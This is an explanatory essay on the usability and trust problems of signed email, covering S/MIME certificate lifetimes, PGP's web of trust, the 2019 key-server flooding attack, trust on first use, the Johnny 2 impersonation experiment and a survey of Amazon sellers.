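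The CA/Browser Forum members who wrote the limit knew it could drive users away. By October 2021, Apple was aiming for 825 days, the figure in Gmail's policy, according to meeting minutes (CA/Browser Forum, 2021). At another meeting that month, members discussed whether a short lifetime would push companies away from publicly trusted certificates (CA/Browser Forum, 2021). Some thought it might instead encourage companies to automate renewal, but one participant pointed out that automation for S/MIME wasn't necessarily widespread.

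A shorter certificate lifetime improves security by limiting how long a stolen key or an outdated name stays usable if nobody revokes the certificate. Renewing more often is little extra work for a firm that does it centrally, but a self-employed accountant has to do all of it herself.

In July 2025 the Forum added rules for ACME, a protocol that lets software prove control of an email address and fetch a certificate without anyone filling in a form. If mail programs adopted it widely, Alice might no longer have to renew her certificates herself. But the rules only permit authorities to issue certificates this way, and somebody still has to build the feature into the programs people use. Companies that run their own authority for internal mail are outside the Forum's rules and can choose any certificate lifetime.

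The earlier cost estimate assumed that Alice renews her certificate every year. If her certificate lasts the full 825 days, her two hours of work come to about 0.9 hours a year (2 × 365 ÷ 825). With the extra hour for other tasks, signing costs her about €75 a year instead of €120. In the case where she runs a firm's finances and Bob reads mail as most people do, signing avoided an expected loss of €100, which is now slightly more than it costs.

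Besides taking up her time, expiry makes Alice decide again whether to sign. Her mail program refuses to send her message and shows a certificate error. She can spend two hours replacing the certificate, or she can switch signing off in the settings and send the message. If few of her correspondents have ever signed anything, and the only reaction to her signatures has been questions about the odd attachment, switching it off is the sensible choice, and probably nobody will complain to her about it.

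PGP avoids this because its keys need not expire, but a key can then look usable for decades after its owner has lost it or lost interest.

If Alice renews her certificate with a new key and Bob's agent lists her by the old one, the agent will ignore her until somebody updates the list. Bob can avoid this by listing her email address and certificate authority instead, but his agent then relies on the authority to check her address properly each time it issues her a certificate.

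### Losing a key and having one stolen

Advice about backing up keys mostly comes from encryption, where losing the private key means Alice can never again read the mail encrypted for her. Losing a signing key is a smaller problem, because her old signatures still pass the check and she can make a new key pair and tell people about it. Theft is the more serious risk for a signer, and every backup is another copy that someone could steal.

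So Alice should back up her encryption key but not her signing key. The Forum's rules allow this, because they permit certificates for signing only, for encryption only or for both. But she would then have two keys to look after, and most people already have trouble managing one.

People in the tests often got backups wrong. PGP 5.0 reminded users to make a backup only when they closed the key program, and then suggested a folder on the same disk, which is no use if the disk fails. With PGP 9, four of the six participants managed a backup after much searching. One of the others overlooked the "Include Private Key(s)" box and so saved a file without the private key, the only part that could not be replaced. The other never discovered that he had to choose "Export". People also forget passphrases. One of the twelve people in the 1999 test forgot hers during the session and had to start again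 with a new key pair.

Revoking a key is the most demanding part of PGP for a novice. The owner withdraws a key by publishing a revocation certificate, which she can't make if she has lost the private key or forgotten its passphrase. PGP's advice was therefore to make the certificate in advance and keep it safe. In PGP 5.0 this meant backing up the key ring, revoking the key, making a second backup that contained the revoked key, and then restoring the first. The revocation had no effect on anyone else until the user sent it to a key server, but the program's warning could give the impression that this happened automatically.

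Whitten and Tygar asked three of their most successful participants to prepare such a certificate. One made a test key, revoked it, and seemed to think he had finished. Another backed up her key ring, revoked her real key, and emailed the campaign manager that she didn't know what to do next. The third ignored the request because she was still working on another problem. Three people is a small sample, but they were among the four who had succeeded at the main task, so the other eight would probably have done no better.

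S/MIME handles this better. The authority can revoke Alice's certificate even if she no longer has the private key, and the Forum's rules require it to if it learns that someone has received the key without her permission. This works only if Alice notices the theft and reports it, and Bob's program then receives the revocation. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so she may notice nothing until somebody asks about a message she never wrote.

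## Finding out whose key it is

Once Alice has a signing key, Bob needs a reason to believe that the public key on his computer is hers. This step is easy to skip. Of the eight participants in Whitten and Tygar's study who fetched their teammates' keys, five never asked whether the keys were genuine. Bob can check the key himself, rely on other people who have checked it, rely on an authority that his mail program accepts, or ask the organisation that runs Alice's email address.

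### Comparing fingerprints

Bob can check the key himself with only a telephone. A fingerprint is a digest of a public key short enough to read aloud. GnuPG, a free program that implements OpenPGP, writes it as 40 or 64 hexadecimal digits. The check has five steps.

1. Bob gets the key from anywhere, even from a source he doesn't trust.
2. His program computes the fingerprint and displays it.
3. He phones Alice on a number he already had, because a number in the same email could be Charlie's.
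4. Alice reads out the fingerprint that her own program shows, and Bob compares every digit.
5. If they match, Bob signs Alice's key with his own private key. His program then remembers the decision and can detect it if someone tampers with the key later.

Bob has to compare the whole fingerprint. Many PGP users relied on the short key ID, which has only eight hexadecimal digits, or about 4.3 billion possible values (16⁸), so an attacker can generate keys until one has the same short ID as Alice's. Sequoia PGP's *Hagrid* (2019), which announced a new kind of key server, gives evil32, a collection of such look-alike keys, as an example of the vandalism that had become common on the old servers.

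A phone call is strong evidence if Bob knows Alice's voice, but the number of calls grows quickly with the size of the group. If 20 colleagues all want to check one another's keys, they need 190 calls (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and the next person to join adds 20 more. Calling a stranger helps little, since Bob can't tell whether the voice belongs to the right person.

### The web of trust

PGP's web of trust lets Bob reuse checks other people have made. GnuPG keeps two ratings for each key on his ring, one for each question Zimmermann told users to keep apart. Validity is the program's estimate of whether the key belongs to its named owner, and owner trust records how far Bob relies on that owner to check other people's keys before signing them. According to GnuPG's handbook, owner trust has four levels (unknown, none, marginal and full), and everyone except Bob starts at unknown.

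The program computes validity from the signatures on the keys and Bob's owner-trust ratings. With the default settings in GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, the calculation works like this:

1. Treat Bob's own key, and every key he has signed himself, as valid.
2. For any other key K, consider only the signatures on it that come from fully valid keys. Let *F* be the number of those signers whom Bob trusts fully and *M* the number whom he trusts marginally.
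3. Accept K as valid if *F* ≥ 1 or *M* ≥ 3, as long as the chain of signatures from K back to Bob's own key is no more than five steps long.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more keys become valid.

Suppose Bob has checked the keys of Carol, David and Frank by phone, signed them, and given each owner marginal trust. He then receives a signed message from Grace, a supplier he has never met.

| Event | *F* | *M* | Grace's key |
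|---|---|---|---|
| Carol and David have signed it | 0 | 2 | Marginal, so not accepted |
| Frank signs it too | 0 | 3 | Valid |
| Frank revokes his own key | 0 | 2 | Marginal again |

One of GnuPG's automated tests, included in the source code of the DragonFly BSD operating system, uses almost the same people. Grace's key stays marginally valid while only Carol and David have marginal trust, and becomes fully valid when Frank is given marginal trust too.

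The last row of the table follows from step 2, because a revoked key is no longer valid and its signatures stop counting. If Frank checked Grace's key carefully but later lost his laptop and revoked his own key, Bob's program would stop accepting Grace's key as soon as it learned of the revocation, even though Grace had done nothing wrong. Any key that Bob had accepted purely on Grace's signature would become invalid too.

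Bob has to set owner trust by hand. The Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* explains that a key plays no part in calculating whether other keys are valid until the user has rated its owner. If Bob had signed the keys of a hundred people and rated none of them, a stranger's key signed by all hundred would still not be valid. To accept Grace's key, he had to make three phone calls, sign three keys and rate their three owners. His colleague has her own ratings, so her program may give a different result for the same key.

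People easily mix up the two ratings. GnuPG's handbook says in a footnote that the program uses the word "trust" for both. The handbook also gives the default rule as three marginal signatures, then illustrates it with an example that needs only two. A reader reported this to GnuPG as an error, and the reply was that the text was correct but confusing.

Signatures on keys are less informative than they look. A signer can record how carefully they checked a key, from level 1 (no check) to level 3 (for instance, meeting in person, seeing a passport and exchanging emails). By default, GnuPG doesn't prompt for a level and records 0, meaning the signer makes no claim. When GnuPG computes a key's validity, it ignores level 1 signatures but counts level 0 ones. So Carol's signature on Grace's key counts if she leaves the level at the default, but not if she records that she couldn't check the key.

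An AI agent that accepted instructions signed with any valid key could obey people Bob has never heard of, up to five introductions away from him.

### How much of the web is connected

In a group of users who can all reach one another through signatures, each must have signed somebody else's key. In the 2016 copy of the key servers that Braun and Oostveen analysed, only about 400,000 of 4.11 million keys had been used to sign another. At most one key in ten could therefore belong to such a group. The real proportion is probably much lower, since two friends who sign only each other's keys can reach only each other. Bob can reach even fewer keys, because he also needs short chains and signers he has rated.

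Abandoned keys are harder to count, because an owner who loses interest rarely revokes the key. The 29% of Braun and Oostveen's invitations that bounced give a rough minimum. An abandoned key can still have valid signatures on it, and its owner's signatures on other people's keys still count.

GnuPG's manual says that even security-conscious users rarely take the time to sign keys and rate signers thoroughly. It calls its evidence anecdotal, but the counts support the claim.

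### Key servers and the 2019 flood

Bob can't use Carol's signature on Grace's key until it reaches him, and key servers were the usual way to deliver it. According to Robert J. Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's FAQ, PGP's supporters in the early 1990s feared that governments would force server operators to replace people's keys, so they decided that servers could add information but never delete it. Servers around the world regularly compared their contents, so if one lost or altered a key, the others would restore it.

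This protected keys against censors, but Charlie could still upload a key under Alice's name and fool Bob. Sequoia PGP explains that the servers were meant for finding updates to keys people already had, such as revocations. People instead used them as a telephone directory and assumed that somebody had vetted the entries. *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* (2023), an IETF draft standard, points out that the standard server software, SKS, gives no assurance that a key is genuine.

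The servers also let anyone attach a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent. In late June 2019, somebody used this to flood the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers, Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Hansen's key ended up with almost 150,000 junk signatures, about the most the servers could handle. Gillmor's received about 55,000, which made it a 17-megabyte download. Gillmor (2019) reported in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that GnuPG usually couldn't import his key from the servers any more. If the flooded key was already on a user's keyring, checking one of his signatures on a piece of software took 145 seconds of computing time instead of well under one.

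The flood made real keys unusable. It didn't make any false key valid, since Bob had not rated the junk signers and his program would have given their signatures no weight. Hansen worried more that someone would do the same to a Linux supplier's key, leaving computers that refreshed it unable to verify software updates.

More than a year earlier, someone had attached about 5,000 junk signatures to the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer, but nobody could fix the problem quickly. Neal (2019), writing for Sequoia PGP, thought that preventing such attacks would require redesigning SKS. Servers could synchronise only if they all kept the same data, so one that filtered out junk would lose sync with the others. According to Hansen, who couldn't delete the junk from his own key, nobody in the community felt qualified to overhaul the software, and no central body could have made every operator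 install a new version.

GnuPG's developers responded within two weeks. Koch (2019), in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, announced that GnuPG would ignore other people's signatures on keys it fetched from key servers. That is still the default. If Bob downloads Grace's key from a server, it arrives without Carol's, David's and Frank's signatures, so GnuPG can't do the calculation in the table. He has to get a full copy from Grace or change the setting. If Frank later withdraws his signature, Bob won't learn that from the server either.

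A replacement server, keys.openpgp.org, had opened a few weeks before the attack. It emails the address on an uploaded key and lists the key under that address only if the owner confirms. Each address can have one key, and the owner can remove the listing. By default the server leaves other people's signatures off the keys it gives out. By November 2019 people had confirmed 100,000 addresses.

If a key's owner hasn't confirmed an address, the new server supplies the key's revocations but omits the name. GnuPG rejects keys that have no name on them, and in March 2020 its developers declined a patch that would have changed this. Unless Bob's copy of GnuPG includes the patch, he may not learn that such a key has been revoked.

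The old network shrank. Mozilla closed its server, citing the attack. In June 2021 the pool that directed users to the volunteers' servers also closed, because people were using European data-protection law to demand that it delete their details and, according to a message on the GnuPG mailing list, it couldn't make the individual operators comply. pgpkeys.eu's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024* defends the remaining servers as a vital service but admits that they still don't fully exchange keys with one another.

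PGP users disagreed about whether losing other people's signatures mattered. Ryabitsev (2019), in *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*, quotes Teemu Likonen's argument from June that the web of trust generally works only in close communities whose members can verify one another's keys, and that such groups can share keys through their own websites. In July, Michał Górny (2019), in *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*, called the new server "harmful to OpenPGP users" because it left those signatures out, and said that it defeated the purpose of using OpenPGP. Likonen's view fits the numbers better, since about 85% of keys had no signature from anyone else. But it gives up the web of trust's original promise of introducing strangers to each other, which is what Bob needed with Grace.

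### Certification authorities

With S/MIME, Bob doesn't rate anybody, because his mail program accepts any certificate that leads back to an authority on its list.

To get the cheapest type of certificate, Alice sends the authority her public key and email address. The authority emails a random code to that address, Alice returns the code, and the authority signs a certificate that links the address to the key. This shows that whoever applied could read mail sent to that address on that day, but not that the person's name is Alice or that she works where Bob thinks she does. Certificates that include a person's or company's name require further checks, such as checks of identity documents or company records.

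If Charlie gets into Alice's mailbox for ten minutes, he can get a genuine certificate for her address with his own key in it. It can stay valid for the full 825 days unless someone notices and has it revoked. He can also register a domain that looks like her firm's and get a genuine certificate for an address there.

Software suppliers decide which authorities to accept. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google each keep their own list, based on published rules and audits, and an employer can add its own authority to staff computers. Bob can edit the list too, but Clark and colleagues cite a case study by Kapadia, who complained that suppliers install too many authorities and that users can't easily tell which ones deserve trust. The number matters because each authority can normally vouch for any address, so one careless authority is enough to put Bob at risk. PEM, the failed predecessor of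 S/MIME, restricted which names an authority could certify, and Clark and colleagues say this largely ruled out rogue certificates.

If an authority fails badly, a supplier can drop it from the list. In the best-known case, on the web, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued themselves certificates for Google's sites, among others. The fraud was discovered when a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning from Google's browser, which had a built-in record of Google's real keys. Browser makers removed DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Its honest customers, including the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates in a hurry.

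Dropping an authority is therefore a powerful but indiscriminate sanction, and a supplier would hesitate to use it on an authority with millions of customers. It also depends on somebody noticing a false certificate. Website owners can search public logs for certificates they never requested. Clark and colleagues describe a proposal to extend such logs to email, but Alice has no comparable place to look for a false certificate in her name.

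### Asking the owner's domain

After the flood, anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to switch from key servers to Web Key Directory (WKD), in which the organisation that runs Alice's email domain publishes her key. Gillmor also recommended WKD, along with DANE, which puts keys in the domain name system. A WKD lookup has four steps.

1. Bob's program takes the domain from Alice's email address.
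2. It computes a digest of the part before the @ sign, which serves as a file name.
3. It requests that file over an encrypted connection from a fixed location on the domain's web server.
4. If the file contains a key with Alice's address on it, the program adds the key to Bob's ring.

With WKD, no outside authority has to vouch for Alice, though the encrypted connection still depends on the authorities that certify websites. WKD provides about as much evidence as a cheap S/MIME certificate, since it ties the key to an address without verifying who the person is. This adds little risk for a firm, which already controls its employees' mailboxes. Someone with a free email account can use WKD only if the provider offers it, and has to trust the provider not to publish a different key.

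When Bob wants to encrypt a message to an address and has no key for it, GnuPG looks for one through WKD by default. It doesn't do this when he receives a signature from an unknown key. The manual's reason is privacy, since whoever runs the directory could see when he checked the message and from which internet address. Bob can turn on automatic retrieval or look up the key himself.

When Alice leaves the firm, an administrator can delete her key from the directory, and new lookups will find nothing. But the copy on Bob's keyring would remain, as would any copy on his agent's list of trusted authors.

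| Method | Who does the work of listing | Who can remove an entry | How a wrong entry comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing fingerprints | Bob, with one call per key | Bob | The fingerprints differ, or Alice denies having sent a message |
| Web of trust | People who sign keys, and Bob, who rates them | Bob on his own ring; a signer can withdraw a signature, if the news reaches Bob | A signer discovers the mistake, or Bob contacts the real owner |
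| SKS key servers | Anyone who uploads a key | Nobody, by design | Alice finds a key she didn't make under her name |
| keys.openpgp.org | The owner, by confirming an email address | The owner of the address | Alice looks up her address and finds another key |
| Certification authority | The authority checks applicants; software suppliers choose the authorities | The authority revokes a certificate; the supplier, an employer or Bob drops an authority | An audit, an investigation or a victim's complaint |
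| Web Key Directory | Whoever runs the email domain | The same administrator, but not from rings that already have a copy | Alice or the administrator looks up her address and finds another key |

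## Trusting a key the first time it appears

Bob can also skip the check. With trust on first use, his program stores the key that arrives with the first signed message from an address and checks later messages against it. Nobody has to phone anyone, rate signers or apply to an authority. The method, also called key continuity management, became common with SSH, a tool from the 1990s for logging in to remote computers.

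When a message arrives, the program works like this:

1. It takes the address in the From line and looks for a stored key.
2. If there is no stored key and the message is signed, it stores the key and tells Bob that the sender is new.
3. If there is a stored key and the message is signed with it, it accepts the message silently.
4. If the message is signed with a different key, it warns Bob that the key has changed.
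5. If this sender usually signs but the message is unsigned, it warns Bob about that.

Only step 3 runs without Bob. He has to decide what to do about a new address with a new key, a changed key, and an unsigned message from someone who usually signs. An impostor, Charlie, can create any of these cases. He can open a new account in Alice's name and sign with his own key, forge her usual address and sign with his own key, or forge her address and not sign at all.

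The method shows that Bob is dealing with the same party as last time, but not who that party is. If Charlie writes first, posing as Alice, the program stores his key under her name and later warns Bob about the real Alice.

### Johnny 2

In 2005 Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested whether novices could handle these three cases, in the experiment that Brooke and Paige cite. Garfinkel's MIT doctoral thesis, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems* (2005), describes it in full under the name Johnny 2. The experiment reused Whitten and Tygar's scenario of a campaign coordinator with a secret schedule. The 43 participants had all said they knew nothing about public key cryptography. They used Outlook Express, a common mail program of the time, with their keys already installed.

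An add-on called CoPilot drew a coloured border around each message and explained the colour in a line of text.

| Border | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Yellow | First signed message from this address |
| Green | A later message signed with the same key, with a count of earlier ones |
| Red | Signed with a different key from before; a button let the user trust the new key |
| Grey | Unsigned, from an address that usually signs |
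| White | Unsigned, from an address not seen before |

Garfinkel gave unsigned messages a grey border, not a red one, because honest people often wrote from phones or webmail that couldn't sign. CoPilot was a mock-up in which the experimenter's computer sent each message with its border already in place.

Each participant received up to eight messages. The campaign manager, Maria, introduced herself, sent the schedule and asked the coordinator to forward it to two colleagues. A third colleague, Ben, then asked for a copy. All of this was genuine. The attacks came next:

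- A message from Paul's usual campaign address, signed with a new key, said that his computer was giving trouble and asked for a copy to his Hotmail account as well (red border).
- A message from a Hotmail address that the coordinator had never seen, signed with its own key, claimed to be from Sarah, working at home (yellow).
- An unsigned message in Maria's name said that the office phones were down and told the coordinator to send the schedule to Paul and Sarah immediately (grey).

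Garfinkel began with two groups. One saw the coloured borders, and the other saw the same grey frame around every message with no explanation. After about a dozen sessions, he noticed that people with coloured borders were falling for the attacks too. Many mistook the border for part of the mail header and didn't read it, and one called the colours "very annoying". He therefore added a third group that also received a written explanation of the colours. The experimenter read it aloud in 50 seconds, warning participants that a red or grey border might mean someone was impersonating the sender, but telling them only that yellow meant the key was being used with that address for the first time.

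The table shows how many people tried to send the schedule to the attacker.

| Attack | No indicator | Coloured borders | Borders and briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known address, changed key | 10 of 14 (71%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| New address, new key | 11 of 14 (79%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Known address, unsigned | 9 of 11 (82%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Garfinkel's table lists 75% beside the 9 of 11, which is actually 82%, so one of those figures is wrong. The bottom row is also harder to interpret than the others. Garfinkel planned to send the unsigned message only to people who hadn't already fallen for both earlier attacks. At most seven people in the group with no indicator met that condition, yet 11 received the message.

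The clearest result is for the changed key, where the difference between the groups is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). But the borders alone protected one person in 14, and nearly all of the improvement came with the 50-second briefing. The improvement was smaller for unsigned messages and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and for new addresses it was not significant (p = 0.31). With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit against new addresses, but they still fooled 9 of the 15 briefed people, which is a bad result whatever the comparison.

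Participants also faced several attacks in a row. Nobody in the group without indicators resisted all of them, compared with 29% of those who saw borders and 33% of those who also got a briefing. So two-thirds of the people briefed on what the colours meant still tried to send the secret schedule to the opposing campaign at least once.

### Why the new address worked

The yellow border was accurate but didn't help, because a message from someone really writing from home for the first time would have had the same border. Participants had already seen a yellow border on Maria's first message, which was genuine.

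The briefing never told participants that a yellow message could be an attack, which might seem to explain why they trusted it. Garfinkel rejects this explanation because many participants argued aloud about whether the message came from the real Sarah before deciding to trust it. They were suspicious, but a sentence about impersonation might still have persuaded some of them not to trust the message, as it seems to have done with red. The warning would also have had a drawback, since Bob gets yellow messages from every new customer and can't treat all of them as fraud.

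Only two participants noticed that the Hotmail address misspelled Sarah's name, and one of them sent the schedule anyway. Some encrypted the schedule to protect it, assuming that only campaign members could open it. But Outlook Express added the certificate from any signed message to the address book, including the impostor's, so it would encrypt messages to her without a warning. Participants took the stored key to mean that the address belonged to the campaign.

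People's own checks often went wrong. Several wrote to a colleague's known address to ask whether a request was genuine. This was sensible, but their questions contained nothing that only the real colleague could repeat back, so the next message to arrive could look like the answer. One participant, a doctoral student in education, mistook the unsigned message from the false Maria for a reply to her query. She saw CoPilot's grey border, understood that Maria usually signed, and sent the schedule anyway. "She is the big wig. So I will do what she tells me," she said. When a signed message from the real Maria arrived next, the student realised her mistake and reported it.

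Of the 43 participants, 22 asked to use the phone. In the scenario the phone lines were jammed, as the attacker claimed, which made the attacker more believable. With a working phone, some of these people would have caught the fraud, so the attacks' success rates may be higher than they would be in an ordinary office.

The experiment also favored the method because every red border participants saw marked an attack. None appeared because a colleague had bought a new computer, and participants had not spent a year clicking through harmless warnings. The 13% figure therefore describes how people reacted to the first red border they had ever seen, less than an hour after someone had explained it to them.

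### What SSH users do

SSH users have used trust on first use for much longer, and most of them are technical. Before logging in, the user's program asks the server for its public key and compares it with a file of stored keys. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) describes the possible outcomes. If the key matches, the connection goes ahead. If the server is new, the program shows the key's fingerprint and asks whether to continue. The user is supposed to check the fingerprint with the server's administrator, for example by phone. If the key has changed, OpenSSH, the most widely used version, prints a large warning that someone may be intercepting the connection, and disconnects.

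Few users seem to check a server's key. Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, planned to test whether people would notice a false fingerprint that resembled the real one. He first asked support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many had ever called or emailed to verify a server's key after it changed. The staff couldn't remember or find a record of a single case from the past several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because a similar-looking fingerprint couldn't lower a verification rate that was already zero.

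This is support staff's recollection, not a measurement, and some users may have asked a colleague or read an announcement. But across several thousand people and several years, somebody would probably remember if even 1% had checked. Later work points the same way. *SSH-Passkeys* (Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner, 2025), which includes a study with 40 SSH users, describes even knowledgeable users as failing to verify fingerprints. *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, a 2007 blog post, is by a user who admitted to seldom checking them. That day the user had mistyped "sourceforge" as "soruceforge", accepted the unknown server's key, and got as far as the request for a password. Because the mistyped name was a new address, the program had no earlier key to compare and could only show its usual prompt for a new key.

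Attackers have also found ways to make the user's program ask the routine question about a new key instead of showing the loud warning about a changed one. Gutmann describes a tool that sat between the user and the server and made the server appear to use a different version of the SSH protocol. Each version had its own key, so the user's program found no stored key for that version and treated the server as new. OpenSSH has since dropped the old version, but email has the same problem, because if a changed key brings a stern warning and a new address brings a mild one, Charlie will use a new address.

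The warning about a changed key is hard to miss, but it includes instructions for removing it. The text, which Neef and Wisiol reproduce, includes advice to contact the administrator, followed by the file and line that hold the old key, so that the user can correct the entry "to get rid of this message". A user in a hurry can delete that line in seconds, and the program will then treat the server as new.

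Instead of trusting a key the first time it appears, the user's program can automatically look up the server's fingerprint in the domain name system, if the server's owner has published it there. Neef and Wisiol found such records for about one domain in 10,000, more than half of them without the protection that would stop an attacker from altering them. Hennig, Neef and Mayer, in *Fix it*, scanned 26.5 million German subdomains and found records for 0.04%. They could reach a server at 3,267 of these, and at 437 (13%) the published fingerprints didn't match the server's actual keys. One likely reason is that somebody replaced a key and forgot to update the record. Hennig and colleagues then wrote to 518 domain owners whose records were wrong or unprotected, and only 27% fixed the problem.

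### Two versions for email

Mail programs have copied the method in two different ways. Autocrypt, a specification that a group of mail developers published in 2017, puts the sender's public key in a hidden header of every message. The recipient's program stores the key and can then encrypt replies. If a later message carries a different key, the program replaces the old one without a warning. Autocrypt's designers chose this because they wanted to protect mail from people who collect it in bulk without tampering, and they thought questions about keys would drive users away.

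Trusting a key the first time it appears is a reasonable trade-off for encryption. If someone mistakes Charlie's key for Alice's, she can't open a reply encrypted with it, and the mistake soon shows up. For signing it would be useless, because Charlie's forged message would also install the key used to verify its signature.

GnuPG added an optional trust-on-first-use mode in 2015. It records each pairing of a key with an email address and counts the signatures it has verified for that pairing. If no other key is recorded for that address, GnuPG gives the key marginal validity. When a second key appears for the same address, GnuPG reports a conflict and asks the user to choose, unless the two keys have signed each other, in which case it assumes that one person controls both.

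| | New address | Changed key | Usual signature missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | Asks the user to confirm | Disconnects until the user removes the old key | Cannot arise, since every server must prove it has its key |
| CoPilot | Yellow border | Red border, with a button to trust the key | Grey border |
| Autocrypt | Stores the key silently | Replaces the key silently | Keeps the old key for a time, then advises against encrypting |
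| GnuPG's optional mode | Accepts the key as marginally valid | Asks the user to choose | Does not notice, since it only handles signed messages |

When a key changes, OpenSSH, CoPilot and GnuPG leave the user to decide whether to trust the new one, and Autocrypt assumes it is genuine. None of these programs checks for evidence that the new key belongs to the same person.

### Grace buys a new laptop

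Grace, the supplier from the web-of-trust example, has sent Bob signed invoices for two years. His program has stored her key and counted 48 messages signed with it. In March her laptop breaks, and she has no backup of her signing key. She makes a new key pair on a new machine and writes to Bob: "New laptop, so my signature will look different. We have also changed banks. Please use the account below."

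Charlie, who knows that Grace supplies the firm, could send the same message word for word. He would forge her address in the From line, make a key pair under her name, and sign the message. Whether the message came from Grace or Charlie, Bob's program would find a known address, a valid signature and a key that differs from the stored one. With no other information, it must show the same warning. A better program or a stronger algorithm wouldn't help, because Grace has lost her old private key, the only thing that distinguished her from Charlie.

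Bob can use other evidence to tell Grace from Charlie. Domain signing would expose Charlie if he had forged Grace's address, but not if he had broken into her mailbox. Bob could reply and ask whether Grace sent the message, but Charlie can set his own reply address, as the false Paul did in Johnny 2, or answer from Grace's mailbox if he has access to it. The reliable check is to phone Grace on a number from an old invoice.

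If Bob accepts the wrong key, his program will treat Charlie's messages as normal from then on and will warn him when the real Grace next writes.

If Grace had still had her old key, she could have avoided all this by using it to sign the new one. Garfinkel suggested this for expiring certificates, and GnuPG's exception relies on it. It works for a planned replacement but not for a dead or stolen laptop. This weakens the case against backing up a signing key. With trust on first use, an owner who loses their key can't just tell people about the new one, because an impostor would tell them the same thing. A backup would have spared Grace's customers the warning.

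### What harmless warnings teach

People replace computers, lose keys and let certificates expire far more often than anyone forges a key. Garfinkel gives an example from SSH. Students who return to university in September and see a warning that the mail server's key has changed can safely assume that the administrators upgraded the server over the summer. The same warning on the wireless network of a hackers' convention probably means an attack. But accepting the new key in September also gets the students used to dismissing the warning.

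Suppose Bob has 50 correspondents who sign their email, and each of them switches to a new key every four years without signing it with the old one. His program then shows him an average of 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5 harmless warnings a year. If someone sends him a forged message with a changed key once every ten years, he sees about 125 harmless warnings for each one caused by a forgery.

If Bob phones the sender every time and each call takes ten minutes, he spends about 21 hours to catch one forgery (126 × 10 minutes). At €40 an hour that costs €840, so if the forged message asks for €50,000, the firm should want him to make every call. But in nine years out of ten, Bob makes a dozen calls and all of them turn out to be unnecessary. Whenever he is busy and clicks "accept" instead, he saves ten minutes and nothing bad happens. After a few years he has good evidence from experience that the warning means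 a new laptop, so even if he is neither lazy nor ignorant, he will probably click "accept" on the forged one too.

That is why the 13% from Johnny 2 is probably the best case. A briefing explains what a red border might mean, but Bob's experience then contradicts it a dozen times a year. S/MIME certificates could make this worse. If all 50 correspondents renewed at the 825-day limit with a new key each time, a program that relied only on key continuity would warn him about 22 times a year.

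Software can make the warning about a changed key worth reading in two ways. It can reduce the number of harmless changes, by moving keys to new devices automatically or having old keys sign new ones. It can also remove the "accept" button, so that a changed key stops working until someone has called to confirm it. OpenSSH does this only partly, because the user can still delete the old key from the known_hosts file without calling anyone.

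The second option is easy to build for Bob's AI agent, which can ignore Grace's new key until a person edits its list. The agent should also ignore signed instructions from new addresses, because if it followed instructions signed with any key it stored on first use, it would obey anyone who wrote to it. If the agent instead asks Bob to approve the key with one click, as many agent tools do with other permissions, he is back to the same warning and habit.

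## What readers think a signature means

Suppose Grace's key is on Bob's list, it really is hers, and her next invoice arrives with a valid signature. Bob still has to notice the mark his mail program puts beside the message and interpret it correctly. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from a survey of Amazon sellers, some of whom had been receiving signed mail for more than a year without advance notice.

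### The Amazon sellers

In June 2003 Amazon's European arm began signing the VAT invoices it emailed to sellers on its site, using S/MIME and a certificate from VeriSign, a large certification authority. Amazon didn't sign its mail to sellers in the United States, so Garfinkel, Schiller and colleagues (2005) could compare the two groups in *Views, Reactions and Impact of Digitally-Signed Mail in e-Commerce*. In August 2004 they posted links to a questionnaire in Amazon's seller forums. Of the 1,083 people who followed a link, 470 submitted the first page and 417 finished all five pages. Of the 470, 93 came from the European forums and had been getting signed invoices.

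About 61% of respondents had a college or advanced degree, and 82% called themselves comfortable or very sophisticated with computers. Before seeing any terms explained, they were asked what would be true of a message described as "digitally signed" and could tick as many statements as they liked. *S/MIME Survey Results (Sanitized)*, by Garfinkel, Miller and colleagues, gives the full tallies.

| Statement about a "digitally signed" message | Share of 451 who ticked it |
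|---|---|
| The signer somehow certifies the content | 48.1% |
| Nobody changed the message after signing | 23.9% |
| I don't understand the term | 22.6% |
| The sender's name is probably at the bottom | 18.8% |
| Only the intended recipient can read it | 12.4% |
| The message is more likely to be truthful | 11.5% |
| Only you can read it | 7.8% |

Only the second statement is plainly correct, and fewer than one person in four ticked it. The two statements about who can read the message describe encryption.

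The most popular answer, chosen by 48.1%, is ambiguous. "Somehow" certifying the content could mean standing behind the text, which is close to right, or confirming the facts in it, which is wrong. None of the statements said that the message really came from the named sender, so anyone who knew that this was the main point of a signature had to choose "certifies" or tick nothing. One respondent suspected a trick question with no correct answer. The 48.1% therefore doesn't show that half of these people thought signed mail was true. The 11.5% is a better measure of that mistake, and it is fairly small.

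But the mistake may be more common than that. Later, after the questionnaire had explained the terms, 27.5% chose "like having the message notarized" as a good description of a signature. Garfinkel points out in his thesis that an American notary only confirms having witnessed the signature on a document, although many people believe notarized documents are more trustworthy. He adds that signed messages are no more likely to be truthful than unsigned ones.

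Few of the sellers signed their own mail. 2.2% always did and 4.2% sometimes did, while 44.8% never did because they didn't know how. Yet 58.8% thought that online merchants like themselves should sign the receipts they email. Most already had the software to check signatures, since 81.1% used at least one mail program that supported S/MIME, but 58.5% didn't know whether their program could handle encryption.

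### What a year of signed invoices changed

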